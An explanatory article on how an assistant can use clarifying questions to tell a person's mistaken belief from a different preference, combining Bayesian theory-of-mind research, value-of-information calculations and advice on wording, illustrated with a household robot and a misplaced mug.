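# Clarifying questions that tell a person's mistaken belief from a different preference

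## Two explanations for one unexpected action

Robots and software assistants that help people have to work out what a person wants, in large part from what the person does. When the person does something unexpected, they may lack some fact about the situation, or they may know the facts and want something other than the assistant assumed. Both explanations can fit the same behaviour, but they call for different help. A clarifying question is one way to find out which is right. Research on such questions draws on decision theory, cognitive science, robotics and, more recently, work on language models that act for a user.

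Suppose Ana walks to the cupboard where the mugs are usually kept. Somebody put the mugs in the dishwasher last night, so the cupboard now holds only glasses. The household robot has a record of the move, and it expected Ana to want a mug because she normally drinks coffee at this hour. The belief explanation is that she wants a mug and does not know they were moved. The preference explanation is that she knows where the mugs are and wants a glass.

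The robot can err in either direction. If it settles on the preference explanation when Ana wants a mug, it hands her a glass or does nothing. She then opens the cupboard, finds no mugs and starts searching, although one sentence from the robot would have corrected her mistake. If it settles on the belief explanation when she wants a glass, it unloads a mug she doesn't need and perhaps tells her something she already knew. Either error can last beyond that morning if the robot learns from what it sees. It would record a preference for glasses that Ana does not have in the first case, and discard real evidence that her habits have changed in the second.

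Here, a belief is what the person takes to be true, and a preference is what the person wants. The assistant's estimate is separate from both and consists of the probabilities the robot assigns to Ana's possible beliefs and preferences.

The usual formal setting for a helper of this kind is the assistance game, a model in which a person and an assistant share a goal that only the person knows at the start. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trace the idea to papers from 2014 and 2016 and apply it to building houses in Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals. Both players earn the same reward, so the assistant does better if it interacts with the person to resolve its uncertainty about the goal. But in their version the person's action depends only on the goal and the true state of the world, which leaves out Ana's belief about the mugs. A robot that followed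 this model strictly would watch her walk to a cupboard full of glasses and conclude that she wants a glass or made a slip. Laidlaw and colleagues adopt the restriction for simplicity, and it probably does little harm in a building game, but in the kitchen it rules out a mistaken belief as an explanation before the robot has looked at any evidence.

### Several pairs of belief and preference, one action

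The repair is to let the action depend on belief and preference together. Write b for what Ana believes, w for what she wants and a for what she does. Bayes' rule then gives

P(b, w | a) ∝ P(a | b, w) × P(b, w)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The last factor is the assistant's estimate before Ana moves, and the left side is the estimate afterwards. The middle factor is the probability that a person with that belief and that want would act as she did. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, fill it in with a common assumption: people mostly choose actions that look cheap for reaching their goal, and the less cheap an action looks, the less likely it is. The cost that matters is an average over the situations the person thinks possible. The real situation enters only through what the person has seen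 of it.

For Ana there are four combinations.

| Ana wants | Ana thinks the mugs are in | She walks to |
|---|---|---|
| a mug | the cupboard | the cupboard |
| a mug | the dishwasher | the dishwasher |
| a glass | the cupboard | the cupboard |
| a glass | the dishwasher | the cupboard |

Ana's walk rules out only the possibility that she is well informed and wants a mug. She may still want a glass and not have heard about the mugs, though in that case her ignorance doesn't affect where she goes. The walk is equally likely under each remaining combination of belief and preference, so their relative odds depend entirely on what the robot assumed beforehand.

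Which explanation is more likely depends on how confident the robot already was that Ana knows about the dishwasher. In an invented example, the robot starts out 80% confident that she wants a mug and 50% confident that she knows about the dishwasher, and it treats the two as independent. After her walk, the probability that she wants a mug falls to 67%, so a mistaken belief is still the more likely explanation. If the robot instead starts out 90% confident that she knows, the same walk lowers the probability that she wants a mug to 29%, and the robot should fetch a glass.

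*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields, one in economics and one in machine learning, that infer what people want from what they choose. Both face the problem that many reward functions (numerical statements of what a person wants) can explain the same behaviour. The methods are still useful. Rawat and Rust describe a system that learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%. But in such data, a driver who has never heard of a short cut looks the same as a driver who dislikes it.

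The assistant also can't assume that the simplest explanation is correct. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that many combinations of a reward and a way of turning rewards into actions explain the same behaviour, and that a bias towards simple combinations does not in general pick out the true one. "She wants a glass" is the simplest explanation of Ana's walk because it needs no false belief, but it may well be wrong.

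### What people read off a route

People nevertheless make such inferences all the time, and cognitive scientists have measured how. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) showed people short animations of a hungry student choosing between food trucks. There are three trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, but only two parking spots, so at least one truck is always missing. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. In the central scenario, he walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees the Lebanese truck, then turns back and eats Korean. Observers judged that he wanted Mexican food most, then Korean, then Lebanese, even though the Mexican truck never appeared. They also judged that he had set out wrongly thinking it was probably in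 the far spot.

In their first experiment, Baker and colleagues created 78 scenarios by varying the positions of trucks and walls, the student's starting point and his path. They analysed the 73 that made sense as rational behaviour. Sixteen participants rated on seven-point scales how much the student liked each truck and what he had initially believed about the far spot. The researchers compared these ratings with a Bayesian model that infers beliefs and desires jointly, much as the formula above does. Across scenarios, the model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

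A cut-down version, TrueBelief, assumed that the student always sees the world as it is, as the standard assistance game does. It scored 0.72 for desires and −0.02 for beliefs. The near-zero score is expected because this version cannot represent a false belief. The drop on desires matters more for an assistant, because leaving out beliefs made the model worse at inferring desires, which are what the assistant in an assistance game has to learn.

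Some of the student's paths were more informative than others. When he went straight to the near truck, neither the model nor the participants could clearly infer how he ranked all three trucks or what he had thought was round the corner. When he checked the far spot before choosing, both could. Ana's walk to the cupboard is like the uninformative path, because she would have walked there under either explanation. Her reaction when she opens the door and sees the glasses is more informative. If she turns round and looks elsewhere, she wanted a mug.

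In a second experiment, 176 participants were first told the agent's order of preference, then inferred from his path where three hidden food carts stood. The model's inferences again matched theirs closely, with a correlation of 0.91. When someone's preference is known, their actions are good evidence of what they have seen.

These inferences require an agent who plans nearly rationally and whose desires stay fixed for the whole episode. The agent's line of sight and the effort each step takes must also be known. A robot in a kitchen may have some of that, but it seldom knows for certain what a person noticed last night. The correlations are also limited as evidence about real people. The student is a triangle on a screen with no real desires, so the experiment measures agreement between a model and human observers, and both could misread a real person in the same way. Baker and colleagues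 raise a version of this concern, noting that people may assume others act rationally in settings where they do not.

Ying and colleagues later applied the approach to sentences about belief. Their participants watched a player search boxes for keys and rated statements about what the player believed, such as that the blue key must be in box 3. The model's plausibility scores correlated highly with those ratings. The timing in their worked example resembles that of the food trucks, since the statement about box 3 becomes convincing only around when the player looks inside that box.

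But the person may not turn back, and then the ambiguity can remain. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) asked people to explain routes through a small map with two branches of a donut shop, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop. On one route, the agent heads for the café but turns off into the second donut branch, although the first was closer to where he started. On the other, he takes a long route to the café, past a noodle shop that is closed.

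In the experiment closest to Ana's case, 31 people saw the first route and 40 saw the second, without being told what the agent knew or liked. They explained the route in their own words, and the researchers sorted the explanations into categories. Some said the agent did not know about the nearer donut shop, and others said he liked the farther one better. For the long route, one person wrote that the agent had been heading to the noodle shop, found it closed and "ended up settling for vegetarian cafe". Similarly, if Ana opens the cupboard, sees only glasses and takes one, she may have wanted a glass all along or she may be settling for one.

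A third explanation was that the agent meant to eat at the café but gave in to temptation when passing the donuts. People who knew nothing about the agent rated this explanation below false beliefs and preferences. In another experiment, 120 participants rated temptation highest after learning that the agent's knowledge was accurate and seeing two earlier trips that suggested a liking for the café. These participants received both kinds of information at once and rated ready-made explanations, so the shift is not purely an effect of ruling out ignorance. The results still show that the same route can support different conclusions when observers have other information about the person. They also show that false beliefs and different preferences are not the only explanations, since people sometimes know the facts and act against their own preference.

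The model that Evans and colleagues fitted infers beliefs, preferences and susceptibility to temptation together. It needs a predefined set of agent types and a starting assumption that every value within fixed bounds is equally likely. In the results, what the model infers about the agent's preferences depends on what it infers about his beliefs. If the agent firmly believes the noodle shop is open, his long route makes most sense if he also likes noodles a lot, but if he does not believe it is open, the route gives no information about how much he likes them. The paper concludes that a few actions often fail to identify a single set of preferences.

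Seeing more episodes helps only somewhat. In a third experiment, 50 people saw an agent choose donuts twice and the café once, and 54% of them, give or take 7 points, inferred that he preferred the café, which is hard to distinguish from an even split.

### Fixing the preference to find the belief

One way to tell a mistaken belief from a different preference is to hold one of the two fixed. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) did this in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* for another kind of mistake, a misunderstanding of how a system moves. Someone who steers a craft badly may want to land in the same place as everyone else but misjudge gravity.

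The method has two stages. In the first, the person performs tasks whose goals the researchers already know. The algorithm searches for the physics under which the person's actions would have been close to optimal, and infers that this is how the person believes the craft moves. In the second stage, the goal is unknown, and the algorithm uses those inferred beliefs to interpret the person's actions. If a key press would have moved the craft slightly left under the physics the person assumes, the assistant takes whatever action moves it slightly left in the real physics.

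Twelve people tested this method on Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. They played as though they underestimated gravity, and the physics inferred from their play was slower than the game's real physics. With assistance, they landed successfully far more often and crashed far less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. A player's beliefs about the physics can't be observed directly, so the better landings are indirect evidence that the method inferred them correctly. Assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which may explain some of the improvement.

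This inference depends largely on knowing the person's goals. Reddy and colleagues note that their algorithm could in principle run without that knowledge, but that learning the right beliefs then usually becomes too difficult. In a simulated grid world, a rival method that estimated goals and physics at the same time did better than chance but much worse than theirs. Some ambiguity remains even when the goals are known. Given a single task, the algorithm can explain any behaviour by supposing that the person expects every action to lead straight to the target. The researchers therefore collected behaviour on many tasks, so that one set of beliefs about the physics had to fit them all.

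The 2018 method also assumes that the person's picture is stable, which later work does not. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) fits a model of how the picture changes as a person practises with a robot, again from recorded states and actions alone. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who tries to infer what a learner wants while the learner is still learning how to get it. They prove guarantees for some cases and show that no guarantee is possible in others.

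In the kitchen example, knowing the goal would mean knowing that Ana always takes her coffee in a mug. The robot could then infer from her walk that she has not heard about the dishwasher. If it had instead seen her load the dishwasher herself, it could infer that she wants a glass. Usually the robot has neither piece of information, which makes her walk hard to interpret.

### What an answer adds

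Suppose the robot asks "What are you looking for?" before Ana reaches the cupboard. In the formula, a now stands for her answer, and the middle factor changes. Ana would take the same steps across the kitchen whether she wanted a mug or a glass, but she would give different answers. If she says "a mug", only one row of the table fits both the walk and the answer, and the robot can tell her about the dishwasher. This holds whether the robot began 50% or 90% confident that she knew about the mugs, although its conclusion depended on that figure when it could only watch. If she says "a glass", the robot still cannot tell whether she knows about the mugs, but it does not need to for this errand.

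The robot still assumes that Ana understands the question and says what she wants. For a cupboard and a mug, that is a weaker assumption than that the robot knows what she can see and how much effort walking takes, or that her preference is settled in advance. The answer also comes earlier than the evidence from watching, which in the food-truck and key-hunting experiments arrived only after the person had made the wasted trip. And a question can ask about a situation that has not come up, such as what Ana would take if both mugs and glasses were in front of her, whereas watching shows only the choices she happens to face. However, the interruption may outweigh the benefit of the answer, and a badly worded question can fail to distinguish the two explanations, just as watching her walk did.

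## When a question is worth its cost

The robot should ask Ana what she is looking for if it expects her answer to improve its next decision enough to justify the trouble the question causes her. This expected improvement is called the value of information. Howard (1966) and Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, worked out how to calculate it for decisions in general. The robot compares the best result it can expect from deciding now with the best it can expect from deciding after hearing her answer.

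### The best result with and without an answer

Write x for the possible explanations of Ana's walk, a for the things the robot could do, and U(a, x) for how well action a turns out for Ana if explanation x is true. If the robot decides now, it has to choose a single action to cover all the explanations, so the best it can expect is

V(now) = max over a of [ Σ P(x) × U(a, x) ]

where the sum runs over the explanations and P(x) is the assistant's estimate. If it asks first, it can choose a different action after each possible answer y:

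V(after) = Σ P(y) × max over a of [ Σ P(x | y) × U(a, x) ]

P(y) is the probability of hearing answer y, and P(x | y) is the probability of x after updating on that answer with Bayes' rule. The value of information is V(after) minus V(now). The robot should ask only if this exceeds the cost of asking, which covers Ana's time, effort and interruption, measured in the same units as U. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to language agents.

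Suppose that after Ana's walk the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the belief explanation (she wants a mug) and 0.4 to the preference explanation (she wants a glass). It would reach these figures if it had started out 75% confident that she wanted a mug and 50% confident that she knew about the dishwasher. It can fetch a mug or stay out of her way. Say that fetching a mug is worth 10 if she wants one and −5 if she doesn't, because the robot would then get in her way without helping. Staying out of her way is worth 0 in both cases.

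If the robot fetches a mug now, the expected result is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4, which is better than staying out. If it asks first and the answer is certain to be right, it fetches the mug when she says "a mug" and stays out when she says "a glass". The expected result is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The question is therefore worth 2, and the robot should ask if asking lowers the expected result by less than that.

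We can also get the value of 2 by considering only what the answer changes. Without asking, the robot would fetch a mug. If Ana says "a mug", it still fetches one, so asking gains nothing. If she says "a glass", which has a probability of 0.4, asking avoids a loss of 5, so the expected gain is 0.4 × 5 = 2. In this calculation, a question has no value if every possible answer leads to the same action.

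The value of a question also depends on how likely each explanation was initially. Let p be the probability of the belief explanation. When p is above one third, the robot would fetch a mug without asking, and the question is worth 5 × (1 − p). Below one third, it would stay out, and the question is worth 10 × p because the answer may reveal that she wants a mug after all. The question is worth the most, 3.3, when p is exactly one third and fetching and staying out are equally good. If asking costs 1, the robot should ask whenever p is between 0.1 and 0.8. Outside that range, it should act on the more likely explanation, though it will sometimes be wrong.

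Leaving aside the cost of asking, an answer cannot make the expected result worse, because the robot is free to ignore it. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show this geometrically. Each action's expected result is a straight line when plotted against the probabilities. The best available result follows whichever line is highest, which makes a convex curve. Because the curve is convex, its average height over the estimates the robot might hold after an answer is never below its height at the robot's original estimate.

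This guarantee assumes that asking changes nothing else. *On Value and Strategic Role of Information in Semi-Normalized Decisions* considers information that a decision maker acquires in public. Acquiring it can change the judgments the decision maker began with, and its value can then be negative. A robot that speaks to Ana is in roughly this position, because she hears the question. If the question makes her wonder what is wrong with the cupboard, the robot's estimate of what she knows is already out of date.

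### When the answer may be wrong

Ana may mumble, or the robot may mishear her over the kettle. Suppose the robot registers the right answer 80% of the time, whichever explanation is true. It then registers "a mug" with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. Given that answer, the probability that she wants a mug rises to 0.48 / 0.56, or 86%, and the robot fetches one. If it registers "a glass", the probability falls to 0.12 / 0.44, or 27%. This is below one third, so the robot does not fetch a mug.

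The expected result is 0.48 × 10 − 0.08 × 5 = 4.4, so the question is worth 0.4. The 20% error rate removes four fifths of its value. Correct answers of "a glass" still prevent an expected loss of 0.4 × 0.8 × 5 = 1.6, but the robot now sometimes stays out by mistake when Ana wants a mug, which loses 0.6 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.2.

At 75% reliability the question is worth nothing. Below that level, hearing "a glass" no longer brings the probability of a mug under one third, so the robot should fetch a mug whatever it hears. Following the answer anyway would be worse than not asking. If answers are right 70% of the time, for example, following them gives 3.6, compared with 4 for fetching a mug straight away.

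### Correction and informing as alternatives

So far, a wrong fetch could not be corrected. But Ana may say "no, a glass", and the robot then puts the mug down and gets out of her way. If the correction reduces the loss from 5 to 1, fetching a mug at once gives 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1 = 5.6. A perfect answer still gives 6, so the question is now worth only 0.4. Her correction gives the robot the same information as her answer would have, and she has to speak only when the robot gets it wrong. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues build this comparison into a language agent in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026).

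The 80% reliable question no longer has any value in this case, because the robot should fetch a mug whatever she answers. Fetching is now worthwhile whenever the probability that she wants a mug is above 1 in 11, and an answer of "a glass" lowers that probability only to 27%.

All of this depends on whether Ana corrects the robot. Someone who is in a hurry or feels awkward about sending a robot back may just accept the mug. If she corrects half of the wrong fetches and the loss from each of the others is the full 5, the average loss is 3 and a perfect answer is worth 1.2. Some actions, such as a software assistant sending an email, also can't practically be undone. For those, the original calculation with the larger loss applies.

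The robot can also tell Ana that the mugs are in the dishwasher and leave the rest to her. If she wants a mug, she gets it herself, which is worth 8 because she does the walking. If she wants a glass, she takes one from the cupboard, as she would have done anyway. The expected value is 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, before subtracting anything for having to listen to the statement.

| What the robot does | Result if a wrong fetch costs 5 | Result if a wrong fetch costs 1 |
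|---|---|---|
| Fetches a mug now | 4 | 5.6 |
| Asks, answer always right | 6 | 6 |
| Asks, answer right 80% of the time | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Informs Ana | 4.8 | 4.8 |

These figures leave out the burden of asking and of informing. If the penalty for a wrong fetch is 5 and answers are perfect, asking scores 1.2 higher than informing, so informing is better only if a question is more burdensome than a statement by over 1.2. It might be, since Ana has to reply to a question but not to a statement. For informing to also be better than fetching the mug unasked, the burden on her of listening to the statement must be less than 0.8.

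Asking is better than informing Ana only because the robot can then do the fetching, which is worth 2 more than Ana doing it and matters only if she wants a mug. If the robot could not open the dishwasher, even a perfect question would have no advantage over informing her, before counting any costs. If answers are right only 80% of the time, asking is worth 4.4, which is less than the 4.8 from informing her. The robot doesn't need to understand what Ana wants to inform her, because she applies her own preference to the fact.

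Informing works only if she hears the statement and believes it. If she does so only 70% of the time, informing is worth 3.4 and the robot would do better to fetch a mug. When mistakes are easy to correct, fetching immediately is better than informing, even if she always hears and believes the statement. Any of the three choices can therefore be right, depending on how bad mistakes and interruptions are.

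### Less uncertainty is a different goal

Many systems choose their questions by information gain, which is how much the assistant expects an answer to reduce its uncertainty, whether or not any decision changes. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. For two possibilities with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is measured in bits. An even split between two possibilities has an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has 0. An answer that is certain to be right removes all uncertainty about what it settles, so its information gain equals the entropy before the answer.

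With the probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4, asking whether Ana wants a mug or a glass gains 0.97 bits of information. If the dishwasher holds red and blue mugs, and the robot thinks she is equally likely to prefer either colour, asking about colour gains 1 bit. A robot that picks the question with the larger information gain will therefore ask about colour first. But if any mug will do, the colour question is worth 0, while the question about mug or glass is worth 2. Ana would spend time answering the colour question, and her answer would not help the robot decide whether to go to the dishwasher.

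The two measures can also rank the same question differently for two robots. Suppose one robot is 67% sure that Ana wants a mug and another is 29% sure, the figures from the earlier example. The first is slightly more uncertain (0.92 bits against 0.86), but a perfect answer is worth 1.7 to it and 2.9 to the second. Without asking, the first robot would fetch a mug and the second would stay out, so an answer can save the first a loss of 5 or show the second a chance to gain 10.

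An unreliable answer can also be useless even though it carries information. If answers are right 70% of the time, the robot still gains 0.11 bits from asking the question about mug or glass, but it fetches a mug whatever the answer is.

Information gain also does not change with the stakes, which both Dong and colleagues and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues criticize. Suppose the dishwasher is in the middle of a cycle, and opening it for a mug nobody wants carries a penalty of 50 instead of 5. The robot would now leave the dishwasher closed if it could not ask, and the value of a perfect answer rises from 2 to 6, but the information gain is still 0.97 bits.

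The measures agree in one simple case, where there are two possibilities, the answer is certain to be right and every mistake is equally bad. A more uncertain assistant then always has more to gain from asking. Information gain can also be calculated without putting a number on how much Ana minds an unwanted mug. It is therefore a reasonable choice when an assistant cannot estimate the consequences of its mistakes, provided somebody has already limited the questions to ones that bear on the task. But it can't be used to compare the benefit of a question with the time it takes, so a designer has to add a stopping rule, such as a fixed number of questions or a level of confidence.

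### Two causes that leave the same record

*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) proves a general condition for asking in a related problem, where a language agent remembers a user's preferences over weeks. Suppose the agent has recorded that the user likes detailed technical explanations, and then reads a sentence stating that the user now wants short summaries. The user may have changed their mind, or someone else may have written the sentence in a document the agent happened to read. The agent sees the same sentence in both cases. These two causes differ from a mistaken belief and a different preference, but the difficulty has the same form as with Ana's walk.

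In their theorem, the agent either accepts the new preference or rejects it. A wrong decision costs 1 and a right one costs nothing, and the two causes are equally likely before the agent looks at the record. Let e be the probability that the agent's best guess from the record is wrong. This can be anything from 0, when the record settles the matter, to one half, when it gives no help. Asking the user has a fixed cost κ, and the answer is wrong with probability ε. An agent that asks and then does what the answer indicates has an expected loss of κ + ε, whatever the record contains. It should therefore ask where

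e > κ + ε

and rely on its own guess where e is smaller. If answers are wrong 10% of the time and a question costs 0.15 (that is, 15% of the cost of a wrong decision), the agent should ask whenever its best guess has more than a 25% chance of being wrong.

The theorem also implies that asking every time beats never asking when the expected loss from always asking is lower than the average error of the best guess from the record. Averaged over all the records the agent might see, that error is ½ × (1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the records left by the two causes are. It is 1 if no record could come from both causes and 0 if each record is equally likely under either cause. With a TV of 0.4, the best guess has an average error of 0.3, while an agent that always asks in the example above has an expected loss of 0.25.

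Ana's walk to the cupboard is the extreme case, with a total variation distance (TV) of 0. If the two explanations start out equally likely and each kind of mistake costs 1, a question is worth asking when its cost plus its error rate is less than one half.

The assumptions limit when an assistant can use this result. A household robot seldom starts from even odds, and its mistakes are seldom equally bad. In the kitchen example, missing a chance to help loses 10 and an unwanted mug loses 5, so a question was most valuable at a probability of one third rather than one half. The simple threshold also requires the answer to be wrong equally often under both causes, because otherwise the expected loss from asking depends on which cause is more likely.

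The exact threshold applies only to agents that follow the answer and disregard their earlier estimate. Hossain and colleagues point out that an agent that combines the two does at least as well, and that asking may be worthwhile for it in more situations. They also acknowledge that the argument is nearly circular, because they define a genuine change of preference partly by what the user confirms, and the question asks for that confirmation. The theorem takes the accuracy of the answer as given, so it shows that a question can beat any rule that never asks if it imposes little burden and gets an accurate answer. How accurately people answer has to be measured.

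The system that Hossain and colleagues built uses a different threshold. It chooses among six actions, such as keeping the old preference, replacing it or asking the user, and it asks when the entropy of its probabilities over those actions exceeds 1.24 nats. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) They chose this figure so that the agent would ask on at most one turn in twelve. But an agent that gives equal probability to just two actions, say keeping the old preference and replacing it, has an entropy of only 0.69 nats and would not ask, even though an even split is where a question helps most in the theorem's two-way problem.

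On a synthetic test set, 79% of the system's questions came at points labelled as needing one, and the system asked at 70% of all the points with that label. This performance is decent, but the labels came from the program that generated the episodes, so they are weaker evidence than the judgment of users who had to answer the questions.

### Limits of the calculation

The formula looks only one question ahead, assuming that the robot will act as soon as it has the answer. Dong and colleagues and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues make a similar simplification because planning whole conversations takes too much computation. This can make an assistant stop asking too early. With answers that are right 70% of the time, for example, a single question is worth nothing. But if the robot asks two questions whose errors are independent and hears "a glass" both times, the probability that Ana wants a mug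 falls to 22%, and the robot should stay out. The pair is worth 0.44 before costs. A robot that looks only one question ahead would not ask the first question, because that question has no value on its own.

The value of 2 covers only one errand. If Ana has switched to glasses for good, her answer will also help the robot on later mornings, so 2 can be too low for a question about a lasting preference. It may be about right for a question about where she thinks the mugs are, because she will find out where they are within a minute anyway.

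The calculation treats the cost of asking as known, but in the kitchen someone has to decide how Ana's annoyance at being asked compares with a fetched mug. At a cost of 1, the robot asks whenever the probability of the belief explanation is between 10% and 80%, but at a cost of 2.5 it asks only between 25% and 50%. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the user set the costs, and researchers have measured some of them in people. A fixed cost per question is still a simplification, because the fifth question in ten minutes is probably more annoying than the first.

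Putting the benefits on a common scale is also hard, especially for an assistant that must divide a few questions among different tasks. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes two measures. One, associated with Raiffa and Schlaifer, is the increase in expected utility, where utility is a numerical score for how good an outcome is to the person deciding. The other, associated with Howard, is the most that person should pay for the information. When attitudes to risk matter, the paper advises against using the first measure to compare the value of information across decisions. The kitchen example avoids this problem because it measures everything, including Ana's time, on one scale and considers only averages.

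The reliability of the answers is usually a guess as well. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko note in *Value of Partial Information* (2025) that the classical theory applies to people who know how their information is generated, and that decision makers often know this only in part. A small error can matter. If the robot assumes that answers are right 80% of the time, it will do what they indicate and expect a gain of 0.4. If they are actually right 70% of the time, it ends up 0.4 worse off than if it had not asked, before counting the cost of the question. An answer is guaranteed to do no harm only if the robot weights it according to its true reliability.

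The starting probabilities are the hardest to check. The 0.6 in the kitchen example came from invented figures. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, whose agent has to estimate what users intend from their requests, observe that trustworthy starting probabilities may not be available. Overconfidence is a particular danger because it makes questions look unnecessary. Suppose the robot is 95% sure that Ana wants a mug when the evidence supports only 30%. It calculates that a perfect answer is worth 0.25, so it fetches a mug without asking. At 30%, fetching the mug has an expected result of −0.5 and asking would have given 3, so the skipped question was worth 3.5.

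The calculation also covers only the explanations on the robot's list. Ana might be going to the cupboard to put something away, and want neither a mug nor a glass. If the robot hasn't allowed for this possibility, it assigns no value to finding out about it. And if it asks only "a mug or a glass?", her answer may not reveal it.

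## How to word a question that separates the two explanations

The value of a question depends on how well its answers identify the right explanation, and the wording has a large effect on that. A good question has answers that are much likelier under one explanation than under the other. For any answer y, the robot can check this with the likelihood ratio

P(y | preference explanation) / P(y | belief explanation)

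By Bayes' rule, the robot multiplies its odds by this ratio when it hears the answer. In the kitchen example, it starts with odds of 2 to 3 that Ana wants a glass rather than a mug (probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6). It should stop fetching a mug once those odds pass 2 to 1, because the probability that she wants a mug is then below one third. So an answer changes what the robot does only if it is more than three times as likely under the preference explanation as under the belief explanation.

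That threshold depends on how sure the robot is that Ana wants a mug before it asks, so wording that helps one robot may be useless to another. A robot that was only 29% sure would stay out of her way by default, but it would go to the dishwasher after an answer that favoured the belief explanation by a factor of just over 1.25.

### Three wordings in the kitchen

The percentages below are invented. The values come from the same calculation as before, without the cost of asking.

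| Question | Answer | Chance if she wants a mug and doesn't know they moved | Chance if she wants a glass and knows | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you want what is in the cupboard?" | "yes" | 90% | 95% | 0 |
| "Did you know the mugs were moved?" | "no" | 80% | 5% | 0.7 |
| "What are you looking for?" | "a mug" | 95% | 5% | 1.6 |

The first question fails because Ana and the robot disagree about what is in the cupboard. If she wants a mug, she says yes because she thinks the mugs are there. If she wants a glass, she says yes because the glasses are there. A "yes" is only 1.06 times as likely if she wants a glass as if she wants a mug, and a "no" is slight evidence that she wants a mug. The robot should fetch a mug whatever she says.

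The question can also do harm. A robot that assumes Ana knows what the cupboard holds would expect her to say no if she wanted a mug, so it would take her "yes" as good evidence that she wants a glass and would not intervene. With the answers in the table, its expected result would be 0.5, compared with 4 for fetching a mug without asking.

*Goal Alignment* (2023) describes a similar problem, in which a person gives a robot a plan based on a mistaken belief about what the robot can do. In the paper's running example, the plan requires climbing a ladder, which the robot can't do. The plan still contains information about the person's goal, but following it literally is no use. Because people find it intuitive to talk about goals, the paper proposes that the robot ask about them directly.

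Asking Ana "What are you looking for?" separates the two explanations because her answer doesn't depend on where she thinks the mugs are. She is 19 times as likely to say "a glass" if she wants one as if she doesn't, so if she says it, the robot can safely stay out of her way.

The knowledge question is less useful, mainly because some people who didn't know will say they did. If Ana wants a glass and says she knew about the mugs, the robot avoids an unwanted fetch, which gains 0.4 × 0.95 × 5 = 1.9 on average. But if she wants a mug and wrongly says she knew, the robot fails to help, which loses 0.6 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 on average. The net gain is the 0.7 in the table.

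Even this figure assumes that Ana knows the mugs have moved if she wants a glass, but she might want a glass and not know. Under the starting assumptions behind the robot's 0.6 and 0.4, this possibility accounts for half of the 0.4. Ana would then usually answer "no" to the knowledge question, just as she would if she wanted a mug. A "yes" becomes only 2.9 times as likely from someone who wants a glass as from someone who wants a mug. This is just below the threshold of three, so the knowledge question is worth nothing. The value of "What are you looking for?" stays at 1.6 because that question is about what she wants.

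However, the knowledge question also tells Ana that the mugs have moved. If she wants one, she can then get it herself, as long as the robot stays out of her way and she knows or asks where they went. Counting that benefit, and assuming she always believes the robot and finds the mugs, the question is worth 1.7 if everyone who wants a glass knows about the move, and 0.9 if half of them don't. Just telling her where the mugs are is worth 0.8 in both cases. So when many people who want a glass don't know about the move, nearly all the benefit of the knowledge question comes from informing Ana, not from her answer.

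As with a plain statement, she also has to believe the robot. *Using Theory of Mind and Transparency for collaboration with social robots* (2025) uses the hypothetical example of a cook who reaches for salt thinking it is sugar. It reports that reluctance to trust the robot's input persisted, and concludes that correcting a belief does not by itself overcome this reluctance.

### When the goal is the same either way

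Asking about the goal does not always work. Suppose a driver takes the long road to work even though the short road has reopened after being closed for weeks. He may not know that it is open, or he may know and prefer the view from the long road. He would answer "Where are you going?" the same way in both cases, so his answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not help tell the two explanations apart.

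The two explanations of Ana's behavior differ in which object she wants, so a question about the object separates them. The driver has the same destination under both explanations, which differ in how he wants to get there, so the question has to be about the road or what he knows about it. He may like the view and also not know that the short road is open.

| The driver | "Where are you going?" | "Did you know the short road is open?" | "If the short road were open, would you take it?" |
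|---|---|---|---|
| doesn't know, wants the fastest route | "to work" | "no" | "yes" |
| knows, likes the view | "to work" | "yes" | "no" |
| doesn't know, likes the view | "to work" | "no" | "no" |

Only the conditional question identifies the drivers to whom a navigation assistant should suggest the short road. The knowledge question separates drivers who know about the road from drivers who don't. If the assistant reroutes everyone who says "no" to the knowledge question, it takes the driver in the last row away from a road he would have chosen anyway.

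Conditional questions have two weaknesses. "If the short road were open" suggests that it is closed, so the driver may become more convinced that it is. People may also choose differently in practice than they say they would. An assistant that knows the road is open can avoid both problems by saying "The short road is open. Do you want to take it?" The driver then makes a real choice with the right facts. The conditional question is more useful when the assistant doesn't know whether the road is open, or when it is trying to learn the driver's preference for later trips.

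Researchers who sort questions by what the assistant is missing usually leave out what the person knows. In a paper on home assistants, An, Xuan and colleagues (2026, *Vision*) propose that an assistant relying on data from other people ask about the user's general preference, such as whether they usually want the blinds closed in the afternoon sun. If the assistant knows the preference but not the current situation, it might ask whether the user is working at the screen. Both questions assume that the user has the facts right, and the proposal is not tested in an experiment.

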